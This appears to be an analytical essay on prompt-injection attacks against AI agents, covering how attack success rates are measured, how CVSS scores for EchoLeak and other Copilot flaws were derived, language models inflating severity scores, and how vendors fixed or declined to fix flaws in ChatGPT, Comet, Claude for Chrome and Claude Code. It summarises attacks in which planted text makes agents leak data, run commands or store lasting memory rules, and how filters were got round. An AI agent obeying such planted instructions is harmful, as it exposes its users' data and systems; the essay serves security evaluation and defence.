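The main reason is that an average rate combines easy and hard cases. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in half the situations an agent meets and never works in the other half, for an average of 5%. Twenty attempts in each situation will succeed at least once in 88% of the vulnerable situations and in none of the rest. The overall rate is therefore 44%, not the 64% that the formula gives.

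Anthropic reported a similar pattern in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The attacks targeted the model as it operated a computer, with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. A scenario is one task with one harmful goal. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All of them were in one scenario, so the success rate there was about 7.5%. If the rate had been 0.54% in every scenario, about nine of the 14 would have had at least one successful attack.

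Attempts can also depend on each other over time. If a developer sets a model's randomness to its minimum, it gives nearly the same response whenever it receives the same input, so 20 repeats may provide little more evidence than one. A vendor may notice the first attempt and block the account or the message, which makes later attempts less likely to work. The attacker may also learn from each failure and improve the chance of success. Twenty attempts on the morning of a talk also test the same model version, which the vendor might replace that afternoon.

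The risk of detection is the best argument against assuming that attackers get unlimited retries. Anthropic calls its own tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to hijack, and repeated attempts raise the risk of being noticed. The detection argument is plausible for 200 attempts against one company but weaker for one email to each of 200 companies, since no single recipient would see a pattern.

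### Comparing versions and checking fixes

The security reply shows that a low attack success rate doesn't make a product safe. But people also want to know whether this month's version is better than last month's, or whether a fix worked, and one successful attack isn't enough to determine either. Every model in the Gray Swan competition failed at least once. If that were the only result recorded, a vendor that cut the attack success rate from 8% to 0.5% would appear to have achieved nothing.

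Suppose an attack works 5% of the time, the vendor announces a fix, and the researcher then fails 20 times in a row. If the fix did nothing, this would still happen 36% of the time. The researcher would need 59 consecutive failures to bring that chance below 5%. For an attack that used to work 60% of the time, four failures are enough. So a researcher who never measured the original success rate doesn't know how many failed attempts would count as evidence of a fix.

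Comparing two versions takes more attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5%, by the usual standard of statistical significance, testers need about 430 independent attempts on each version. Published comparisons can rest on fewer scenarios than their percentages suggest. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, safeguards reduced the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of this kind used 14 scenarios. If the earlier test also had 14, the improvement amounts to three scenarios.

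An average can also hide which harms became less likely. CAISI found that success rates varied widely among its five goals and that running a malicious script was highly dangerous and often successful. A fix that stopped only the harmless emails would improve the average without stopping the worst attack. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) asks testers to report the worst case and the frequency of serious failures along with the mean.

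The larger difficulty is that a success rate depends on the attacks as much as on the product. Anthropic's September card includes results from two versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on the same 40 coding scenarios. With the older version, 2.68% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1, so Opus 5 looked safer. With the stronger version, the rates were 90.93% and 56.87%, so Fable 5.1 looked safer. Gray Swan had trained both versions on the scenarios used in the test, which favours the attacker. Still, someone who saw only the first results could have chosen the model that was more vulnerable to the stronger attacker.

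Changes to the list of attacks have a similar effect. In July, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of hijacking Opus 5 within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September the figure was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks and Anthropic had begun including answers from fallback models. We can't tell from these two numbers whether Opus 5 became less safe. The competition's rates also don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Contestants varied in skill, could see the agent's whole conversation, and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

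A single researcher can sometimes find a weakness that a larger test missed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which software checks the agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve each one. Anthropic hired an outside firm to test it against prompt injection. According to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026), the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported a success rate of 0.00%. By the 3/n rule, 720 independent failed attacks would put the true rate below about 0.4%. Johann Rehberger of Embrace The Red then tried a targeted attack and succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample. Even 6 successes in 10 would imply a true rate of at least 26%. Both results can be true because the firm's zero applied only to its own 72 scenarios, and rerunning those a thousand times would not have revealed an attack that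 wasn't among them.

Customers have had little information for comparing products from different companies. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in mid-2026, only Anthropic's showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's July card includes Gray Swan's figures for OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol, which an attacker could hijack within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, against 2.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5. Both models faced the same attacks, but Anthropic published the comparison and makes the model that did better.

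## Are the severity ratings of agent exploits inflated?

News reports of agent exploits usually give a severity score, not a success rate. In June 2025 the start-up Aim Security announced EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. Aim told reporters that the flaw had a critical CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which publishes its own ratings of CVE entries, rated it 7.5, which counts as high rather than critical.

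People who call severity ratings inflated may mean that raters bend the scoring rules, or that the rules produce high scores even when raters follow them. EchoLeak fits the second complaint better.

### What a CVSS score measures

FIRST, a non-profit organisation for security response teams, owns CVSS. Both raters used version 3.1 for EchoLeak. In this version, a rater chooses a value for each of eight fields, and a formula turns the choices into a base score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* labels scores of 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. The table shows each rater's choices for the eight fields, as reproduced in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database.

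| Field | What the rater decides | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get, from anywhere on the internet to physical contact | Network | Network |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low | Low |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None | None |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether anyone other than the attacker must take part | None | None |
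| Scope (S) | Whether the damage spreads past the security boundary around the flawed component | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information leaks | High | High |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | Low | None |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can put the service out of action | None | None |

A CVSS rater must assume that the attacker already knows about the flaw and that the product is in whatever configuration the attack needs. Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), but that effort doesn't lower the score. The base score also assumes a "reasonable worst case" across all of the product's users. So a presenter who sets up an agent to best suit the attack makes much the same assumptions as the rater.

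None of the eight fields records how often the attack works, though Attack Complexity comes closest. A rater should choose Low if an attacker "can expect repeatable success" and High if success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control, such as a race between two operations that the attacker must try repeatedly to win. FIRST doesn't specify what success rate counts as "repeatable", so a rater could defend either value for an attack that hijacks an agent once in 20 attempts. If the rater chooses High, the score is the same whether the attack works half the time or once in a thousand tries.

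FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, explicitly removes the number of attempts an attacker needs from Attack Complexity. A new field, Attack Requirements, has a value for attacks that depend on particular conditions and may need several launches. Raters can use it to record that an attack is unreliable, but not how unreliable it is.

### How the same flaw scores 9.3 and 7.5

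Each choice has a fixed weight. Microsoft and the NVD agreed on the first four fields, which make up the exploitability part of the score:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The NVD found a high loss of confidentiality (weight 0.56) and no other harm. With Scope unchanged, the impact part is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. The two parts add up to 7.482, and CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, which gives 7.5.

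Microsoft added a low loss of integrity (weight 0.22). The formula first combines the harms:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Because Microsoft also marked Scope as changed, a different impact formula applies:

7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717

The rater then adds exploitability and multiplies by 1.08. The result is 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.293, which rounds up to 9.3.

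Changing Scope alone would have raised the NVD's score to 8.6, and changing Integrity alone would have raised it to 8.2, so EchoLeak is critical only if the rater changes both. If Microsoft had kept its other choices but set Attack Complexity to High, on the grounds that nobody fully controls what a language model does, its score would have fallen from 9.3 to 7.5.

The boundaries between the labels are also less precise than the decimal scores make them look. FIRST's committee sorted combinations of choices into severity levels by judgement, then adjusted the formula to fit, accepting errors of up to half a point. According to FIRST, a combination that the committee considered high could score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

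### What happened with EchoLeak

An attacker needed to send only a single email to an employee whose company used Copilot. Hidden instructions in the email could make Copilot send confidential information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Labs' page *EchoLeak* lists chat history and documents that Copilot had fetched among the data at risk. Aim says Copilot's default configuration had very likely left most organisations exposed.

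Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Goldman reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, dates the complete fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June, and Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

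Both raters set User Interaction to None, which is open to question. Reddy and Gujral assume that the victim asks Copilot for something from time to time, because the leak happens when Copilot answers. "Zero-click", the label Aim and the press used, means only that the victim doesn't have to click on the attacker's material. Under version 3.1, a rater who counted the request to Copilot as user interaction would get 8.2 with Microsoft's other choices and 6.5 with the NVD's. Version 4.0 has a middle value, Passive, for involuntary participation of this kind.

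Microsoft's own ratings of similar flaws also vary. In August 2025 it disclosed another information leak in Copilot and rated it 7.5, making the same eight choices that the NVD had made for EchoLeak, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025), a security firm's copy of Microsoft's data. That October it rated a third leak 9.3, making the same choices it had made for EchoLeak itself (STAR Labs, *CVE-2025-59252*, 2025). The three flaws may differ in ways that justify the gap, but the short public descriptions don't explain it.

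### Who gains from a high or low score

*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that bug bounties typically pay more for more severe flaws. Security companies also gain customers when a flaw sounds alarming. Aim gave *Fortune* the EchoLeak story in advance, and its co-founder Adir Gruss told the magazine that if he ran a company adopting agents, "I would be terrified." Aim's page on the flaw advertises a guardrail product and gives no success rate. It describes a "complete compromise of Copilot data integrity", but in CVSS, integrity is about altering data, and neither rater scored the loss of integrity above low.

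The press also has an interest in drama, and academics can pick up its tone. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind and say that Microsoft issued emergency patches. By their timeline, the fix took about four months and nobody attacked a customer, so "real-world" means only that the product was real. Willison was calmer in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describing EchoLeak as an extended version of a kind of data theft that researchers had already shown in a dozen products.

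The 9.3 came from Microsoft, the product's vendor, and the lower score came from a government database with no commercial interest in the product. A vendor would seem to have reason to prefer a low score, because a high one is embarrassing, may raise the bounty, and signals to customers that they should put off other work to install the fix.

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) found the same pattern more widely when it compared NVD scores with those of the organisations that issue CVE numbers. Vendors often scored flaws higher than the NVD did, while organisations registered as researchers tended to score them lower. These research organisations are authorised to publish CVE entries, so the result is weak evidence about individual bounty hunters. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the simple view that finders exaggerate severity and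 vendors play it down.

Microsoft may have had little reason to avoid a high score. Customers normally use severity scores to decide which software update to install first. But they didn't have to install an update for EchoLeak, and Microsoft had finished the fix before it published the rating. The 9.3 therefore created no work for customers. It mostly drew attention to the flaw and showed that Microsoft had taken the report seriously.

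### How much human raters disagree

The NVD and Microsoft disagreed on two of the eight fields, which is unremarkable. Zhang and colleagues found 44,180 CVE entries that both the NVD and an issuing organisation had scored by January 2025. For 194 of the 266 organisations (73%), the typical entry differed from the NVD's in at least one field. The disagreements were mostly about Attack Complexity, User Interaction and the three kinds of harm.

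Some organisations' own ratings were also inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues cite Microsoft entries with identical descriptions but ratings as far apart as medium and critical. Identical descriptions can hide different flaws, though. The official description of EchoLeak is one sentence about an attacker using command injection to disclose information over a network. An NVD analyst who relied on that sentence would have had no reason to record any loss of integrity. Zhang and colleagues took their results to the NVD and several issuing organisations, and learned that some disagreements were human error and others were justified. They also found that consistency had improved since 2025.

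In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate common types of flaw. Everyone read the same descriptions, so missing information could not explain their disagreements. Participants rated Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope inconsistently, even for very familiar flaws. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% changed the severity level of at least one. Each person rated a handful of flaws, so the share of individual ratings that changed was probably much smaller. Even so, a 9.3 from one analyst on one day is a rough measurement. In the main survey, 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% found it useful.

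These studies covered ordinary software flaws. Prompt injection may be harder to rate, because it's less clear where an agent's security boundary lies and what counts as user interaction. Wunder's participants had trouble with Scope and User Interaction, the fields that matter most to the argument over EchoLeak. But disagreement among raters doesn't by itself show that scores are inflated, since random errors would lower scores as often as raise them.

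### When language models do the scoring

Bounty programmes receive more reports than their staff can easily handle, so some may turn to language models for help with scoring. In a study from October 2026, Feng and colleagues tested this on 240 reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI and machine-learning software. The vendor and the finder had agreed on a full set of CVSS choices for each report. Eight models scored the reports under several styles of prompt, and their errors were skewed in one direction.

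At best, the models assigned the right severity level to 49.6% of reports. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.2%. The models scored between 45% and 91% of reports too high, depending on the model and prompt. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly identified more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

Feng and colleagues examined four reports closely and traced the errors to three habits:

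- The models treated harm that a report said *could* follow as harm that the finder had shown. One flaw let an attacker overwrite files, and every model that gave a usable answer also assumed a serious leak of data.
- They took serious damage as a sign that Scope had changed. FIRST's documentation includes a flaw in Microsoft Word that exposes all of a computer's system files, and marks Scope as unchanged because Word and the files fall under the same authority. All eight models answered "changed".
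- When a report left something out, they assumed the worst.

The Word example is relevant to EchoLeak because Copilot leaked files that it already had permission to read for the employee. One could argue that Copilot and the files also fall under one authority, in which case the NVD's 7.5 follows the rules more closely than Microsoft's 9.3. But one could defend the 9.3 on the grounds that the email came from outside the company and reached data well beyond the inbox.

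Most of the models in the study were old by October 2026, including GPT-4o and several small models that a vendor could run privately. Feng and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5.5 on four reports. One described a website that let a logged-in user change the account's email address without entering a password. The model inferred that an attacker could then take over the account, which the finder had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers reorganised the report to separate the finder's claims from the observed effects, the score fell to 4.2.

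The official scores for that flaw were even further apart, at 8.1 from Huntr and 3.5 from the NVD. The two sources disagreed on three of the four reports. Huntr's score also included the takeover that the finder hadn't claimed, so people can make this mistake too. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous report.

Combining several models' answers doesn't help much, because a vote doesn't remove a bias the models share. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) had language models score more than 31,000 CVE entries and found that they tended to get the same entries wrong.

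A report on an agent exploit seems especially likely to mislead a scorer in this way. The finder shows an agent leaking one document, then explains that the same method could reach everything the agent can read. That may well be true for an agent, but a scorer, human or not, should know which part the finder demonstrated.

### Do attackers use the flaws?

If critics are right that agent exploits get inflated scores, we might expect many high scores and few attacks. The available records for the Copilot flaws fit that pattern, but they are limited. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, and STAR Labs' copies of Microsoft's data list the two later flaws as not exploited. According to GCVE, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded EchoLeak's exploitation status as "none" in its notes on the CVE entry three days after the announcement.

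This is weak evidence that attackers didn't exploit the flaws. Microsoft runs the servers, so it has the logs and outsiders can't check them. Gruss told *Fortune* that the attack also concealed where Copilot's instructions had come from, so a victim would have had little to report. CISA made its note after the fix, when attacks on the live product should no longer have worked. The sample is also very small. Even if the three flaws were a random sample of serious agent flaws, finding none exploited would be consistent with a true exploitation rate of up to 71%.

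CISA also keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which many organisations use to decide what to fix first. It includes only flaws with CVE numbers, so if a vendor quietly fixes a flaw in a hosted agent and nobody assigns it a number, the catalogue omits it, however much damage an attack on it did. Searching web pages and emails for planted instructions avoids this problem, but it only counts attempts. To learn whether any agent obeyed, researchers would need records from the agents' owners.

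A lack of known attacks doesn't set agent flaws apart from other software flaws, because most flaws have a low chance of being attacked in a given month. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a CVE entry within 30 days. On 16 November 2026, its estimate for EchoLeak was 7.2%, which was higher than its estimates for 94% of entries, according to GCVE.

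The EPSS figure is somewhat suspect, because Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak about 18 months earlier. STAR Labs gives estimates of 0.5% and 0.7% for the two later Copilot flaws, one of which Microsoft also rated 9.3. EchoLeak received much more publicity, which may explain much of the difference.

Attack records can't show that a CVSS score of 9.3 is wrong. Wunder and colleagues note that FIRST designed CVSS to measure severity and warns against using it to measure risk. A severe flaw can go unused because attackers have easier options or because the vendor fixed it in time. Readers inflate the score when they treat it as a forecast of attacks or as a success rate.

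### The case that scores are too low

CVSS leaves out some facts that would make agent flaws look worse. FIRST says the score doesn't count the number of customers affected. According to Reddy and Gujral, more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. An unreliable attack on a product that popular can have more victims than a perfectly reliable attack on a niche one, but CVSS can score both flaws the same or score the niche product's flaw higher. CISA marked EchoLeak as automatable, which suggests that attackers could have targeted many companies with little extra effort.

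CVSS also rates one flaw in one product, so a score for Copilot can't account for whether other companies' agents share the underlying weakness, the missing boundary between instructions and data. Gruss's larger worry was that they might.

*SkillVetBench* (2026) uses severity scores to argue that agent exploits are underrated. It tests ways to detect dangerous "skills", which are packages that add abilities to an agent. Skills in the prompt injection category had a low average CVSS 4.0 score of 3.57. Those that exposed data averaged 1.84, although a language model acting as judge marked such skills as suspicious. The paper concludes that the model detected dangers that conventional scoring can't represent.

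That conclusion depends on trusting the judge, and Feng and colleagues give reasons to distrust language models that rate something as more dangerous than CVSS does. The very low averages are also odd, because two official raters gave EchoLeak 7.5 and 9.3, which shows that an agent's data leak can score highly under CVSS. The low averages may come as much from how the scorer applied CVSS as from CVSS itself.

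Vendors can also keep ratings down by deciding that a flaw isn't a vulnerability or by declining the report, which leaves no score to compare. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI flaws often exploit probabilistic behaviour and fall outside traditional ideas of an attack, which makes them harder to classify and report. Published scores can't settle whether vendors underrate agent flaws, because they leave out the cases that vendors dismissed.

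### Scales made for AI

Some organisations have written separate severity scales for AI. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or act on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click, the rating drops one level to important. An injection that only changes what the model writes gets no severity level. Microsoft also doesn't treat extracting a product's system prompt as a vulnerability.

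Readers need to know which scale a "critical" rating comes from. The Copilot flaw from August 2025 was critical on Microsoft's scale but high on CVSS. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, rates prompt injection from low to high.

Microsoft's scale partly accounts for success rates, and its staff also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit. For attacks that infer private information from a model's answers, the attacker must reach "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy" before Microsoft counts the problem as a vulnerability. Microsoft doesn't say what level is sufficient, so outsiders can't apply the rule.

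OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, is developing a broader alternative called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). OWASP argues that CVSS doesn't capture attacks that use carefully chosen inputs, or systems whose behaviour changes with retraining or a reworded prompt. AIVSS offers detailed scoring guides and a checklist, and takes the surrounding environment into account.

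More fields would let raters record more about an agent but also give them more to disagree about. "How unpredictable is this system?" is harder to answer than "Does the attacker need a password?", and trained CVSS users already struggle with Scope. *SkillVetBench* compares its own scale with CVSS category by category, but comparing averages can't show whether two people would rate the same skill alike. To find out, researchers would have to repeat Wunder and colleagues' CVSS study with AIVSS and its rivals, giving many raters the same agent flaws and asking them again months later. A success-rate field would be easier to check than most, since raters could copy in the number of attempts and successes.

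## What happens to an exploit after the vendor is told?

A severity score describes a flaw at the time of rating. By the time another team tries to reproduce the exploit, the vendor may have patched the product, changed something on its servers, or decided that nothing needs fixing. The vendor's response determines what that team can still test.

### Kinds of fix

A code patch with a version number is the easiest vendor response to check. In August 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw that let planted text make GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, run an attacker's commands on a developer's computer. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the flaw affects Visual Studio 2022, a program developers use with Copilot, from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. A tester who still has an old installer can try the exploit on both a vulnerable release and a patched one. If it works only on the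 vulnerable release, the patch is probably the reason. But Copilot also depends on language models that run on servers, which the Visual Studio version number doesn't cover.

A vendor can change a hosted product without telling anyone. If an exploit then stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the vendor fixed the flaw.

Some vendors add a filter that blocks the reported text or text like it. Replaying the original exploit will then give a success rate of zero, even if the same attack still works when reworded.

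Retraining the model can make it resist many attacks at once, including some that nobody has reported. But it usually only lowers their success rates, and the new model differs from the old one in many other ways. A vendor may also retrain without announcing which report prompted it, so a second team that measures a lower rate can't tell how much of the drop came from the fix.

When a vendor adds a permission prompt, whether the exploit works depends on the user. The Hacker News (2026) described a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, that let another browser extension start tasks in the user's name. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated its severity 7.7 if the user has to approve each task and 9.6 if the user has switched approval off. A test report that omits this setting leaves out much of the result. Later versions can also weaken a prompt. Claude Code once warned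 developers explicitly that a project could run code, and let them trust the project with some of its tools disabled. Anthropic later removed that option, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*.

If the vendor refuses to act because it considers the behaviour intended, the exploit should keep working. This makes it easier to reproduce but leaves users at risk, and they may get no CVE entry or advisory to warn them.

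### Six cases from 2025 and 2026

The table covers six reports, with dates from the finders' own accounts where possible. The first, Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, concerns Cognition's coding agent, Devin. Johann Rehberger published it during the Month of AI Bugs, a series of nearly daily posts in August 2025. The security company Radware found ShadowLeak, a data leak in ChatGPT. Chaikin and Sahib wrote *Agentic Browser Security*, which describes an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser, for Brave, the maker of a competing browser. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* covers three coding agents that run on developers' own computers.

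In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts the Claude for Chrome attack among four attacks on agents that researchers published within about ten days in July 2026. Elad Meged of Novee Security presented the Claude Code flaw at Black Hat that August. The version number given for the flaw comes from the advisory database of GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, and the date comes from INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

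| Case | Reported | Fixed | Kind of fix | CVE | Retested? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin, leak of secrets | 6 April 2025 | No fix announced after 120 days | None announced | None known | No fix to test | Embrace The Red |
| ChatGPT, ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | By 3 September 2025 | Change on OpenAI's servers | None known | Yes, and a variant worked | Radware |
| Comet, account takeover | 25 July 2025 | 27 July 2025, then again by 13 August | Not specified | None known | Yes, and both fixes were incomplete | Chaikin and Sahib |
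| Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, lasting trust in a folder | February 2026 | Not fixed | All three vendors refused | None known | No fix to test | Mindgard |
| Claude for Chrome, tasks started by another extension | 21 May 2026 | Not fixed by 14 July 2026 | Anthropic closed the reports | None found | Yes, and the code had not changed | The Hacker News |
| Claude Code, data leak shown at Black Hat | Before 23 June 2026 | By 23 June 2026 | Patch, version 2.1.163 | CVE-2026-54316 | Earlier patches only, and Meged found new flaws | GitLab and INCIBE |

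Response times vary widely. Radware waited 77 days to hear that OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak, though OpenAI may have made the change earlier. Cognition acknowledged Rehberger's report within days but didn't answer later questions about a fix. Microsoft took about four months to deal with EchoLeak. It reserved a CVE number for the Copilot coding flaw on 9 July 2025 and published the entry on 12 August, according to Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025). The fix for that flaw therefore probably took at least a month.

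A quick fix doesn't always work. Perplexity had its first fix in place two days after the report, but that fix failed Brave's retest the next day.

In four of the six cases, someone retested the product after a fix or a closed report and found a remaining problem each time. This doesn't show that most fixes fail, because a researcher who retests a product and finds nothing wrong has little to write about, and cases with a long public history are easier to put in a table.

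### Blocking one attack and removing the weakness

Suppose the vendor of the email agent in the newsletter example adds a filter that recognises the footer asking for a penguin joke. The reported exploit stops working, but the filter misses a footer asking for a joke about seals, and the agent is no better than before at telling the newsletter author's instructions from the worker's. If the footer had instead told the agent to forward the worker's mail, the vendor could remove the agent's ability to send messages while it is summarising. No wording could then get the mail out by that route.

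A narrow fix can be short-lived. OpenAI's changes blocked the original ShadowLeak attack, but Radware got around them "with modest effort", according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. The new version, which Radware named ZombieAgent, could also plant lasting rules in ChatGPT's memory so that data collection would continue in later sessions (Radware, 2026). Radware reported the flaw in September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, the same month that it learned of the ShadowLeak fix. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* dates OpenAI's patch to 16 December, so the second fix took between 11 and 15 weeks.

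Chaikin and Sahib were too optimistic about a fix to Perplexity's Comet browser. Text hidden in a web page could make the browser's agent hand over the user's Perplexity account. After the first fix failed, they tested again on 13 August 2025 and concluded that the flaw "appears to be patched". They published a week later, then learned from further tests that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. They don't say how many attempts they made in the August test, so readers can't tell how reliable its result was.

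According to PPC Land, Brave had found by October that screenshots could also carry hidden instructions into Comet. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison quotes Brave's conclusion that the problem is a "systemic challenge" for AI browsers. Brave is developing its own agent and has an interest in looking more careful than Perplexity, but Perplexity did acknowledge the first report.

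Anthropic's first fix to Claude for Chrome addressed part of the cause. In April 2026 the security company LayerX reported a flaw, later named ClaudeBleed, that let other browser extensions give the agent arbitrary instructions. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic replied a day later that it already knew of the problem, and on 6 May it issued a fix that LayerX called "partial". The fix helped by limiting outside callers to nine preset tasks, but three of these read the user's email, calendar or latest document, and Manifold found that another extension could still start them. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), Anthropic had limited the tasks available but not which callers could request them.

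*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged found three flaws in a version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each turned up after Anthropic had patched the one before. The first let an attacker run code despite 23 security checks. Anthropic then removed the agent's command-line access, but Meged still found two more ways to get secrets out.

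Google and OpenAI responded to Meged's findings by changing how their agents were built. Google, which had given its own flaw a CVSS score of 10, redesigned how Gemini CLI assigns trust. OpenAI split a Codex task into separate jobs so that a less trusted stage could no longer influence a more powerful one. Such changes have a better chance of stopping variants of an attack because they don't depend on recognising the attacker's text. They can still contain mistakes. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, also warned that other projects with similar default settings might remain at risk.

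A retester has to try the original attack and some new ones to tell whether the vendor has repaired the weakness or only blocked the original text. If the original fails but the new attacks work, the vendor has probably just filtered that text. If they all fail, the vendor may have done more than filter it, or the retester may not have found an attack that still works.

### When the vendor won't fix it

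Mindgard's case is the clearest published dispute over whether a behaviour is a flaw. Coding agents ask developers whether they trust a project folder before loading its settings. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI ask only once, so if a colleague, or someone using a colleague's stolen account, later changes those settings, the agent can run a new command on the developer's computer without asking again.

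None of the three vendors disputes that this happens. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and argued that trusting a folder means trusting whatever the project later contains, with ordinary code review as the safeguard. OpenAI gave it the lowest priority and worried that developers who see too many prompts will approve them without reading them. Google said the behaviour was intended.

Mindgard replied that the prompt never tells developers they are approving every future change by every future contributor. It also argued that these settings change so rarely that most developers would go weeks without an extra prompt. The argument about prompt fatigue depends on this claim, but Mindgard offers no data for it. Still, Cursor fixed a very similar flaw in 2025 within 13 days and gave it a CVE number, and Microsoft's VS Code also asks again when these settings change. The extra prompt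 is evidently practical, which weakens the case for refusing.

Anthropic's handling of the Claude for Chrome reports was harder to interpret. It closed one because it was already tracking the underlying problem, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It closed the other as informative because only the extension itself could trigger the behaviour. It then marked the internal report meant to cover the fix as resolved, but the code was unchanged on 7 July, eight releases after Manifold's report. The Hacker News noted that outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic was still working on a fix or had decided to accept the remaining risk.

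PPC Land reported that Perplexity allegedly told the finders of another Comet attack that it saw "no security impact". The security company Tenable published its own advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, for an attack on ChatGPT's memory and marked the attack as unpatched.

Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), a larger set of examples, says many of the flaws had been fixed and that the series was also meant to expose unresponsive vendors. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reviewed the first 15 posts and found that vendors had left an "alarming number" of the flaws unfixed after 90 or 120 days. In most of these cases, it seemed that a fix would have made the tool much less useful.

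It's difficult to tell from the outside how many reported exploits get fixed. Of the 29 post titles in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*, two include a CVE number and two others include the word "Fixed". But titles undercount the fixes, since Willison's list includes a CVE number for a Cursor flaw whose title in *Wrap Up* has none.

### Managing the risk in layers

Vendors also argue more broadly in their defence that no single fix will end prompt injection, so they use several overlapping safeguards to reduce the risk. In June 2026, two members of Google's Workspace team described a "Multi-Layered, Adaptive Architecture" against prompt injection at a conference whose programme Stanford Security Lab (2026) published. Anthropic tells Claude for Chrome users to assume that some risk remains even with its safeguards on, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt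 injection attacks*. Most of Anthropic's original post announcing the extension was about security risks, which Willison (2025) noted with approval in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*.

People who attack these products mostly agree that prompt injection remains unsolved. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called it an "unresolved problem". Chaikin and Sahib propose layered defenses for browsers. The browser would mark page text as untrusted, check the agent's planned actions against what the user asked for, require confirmation before anything sensitive, and keep agent browsing separate from ordinary browsing.

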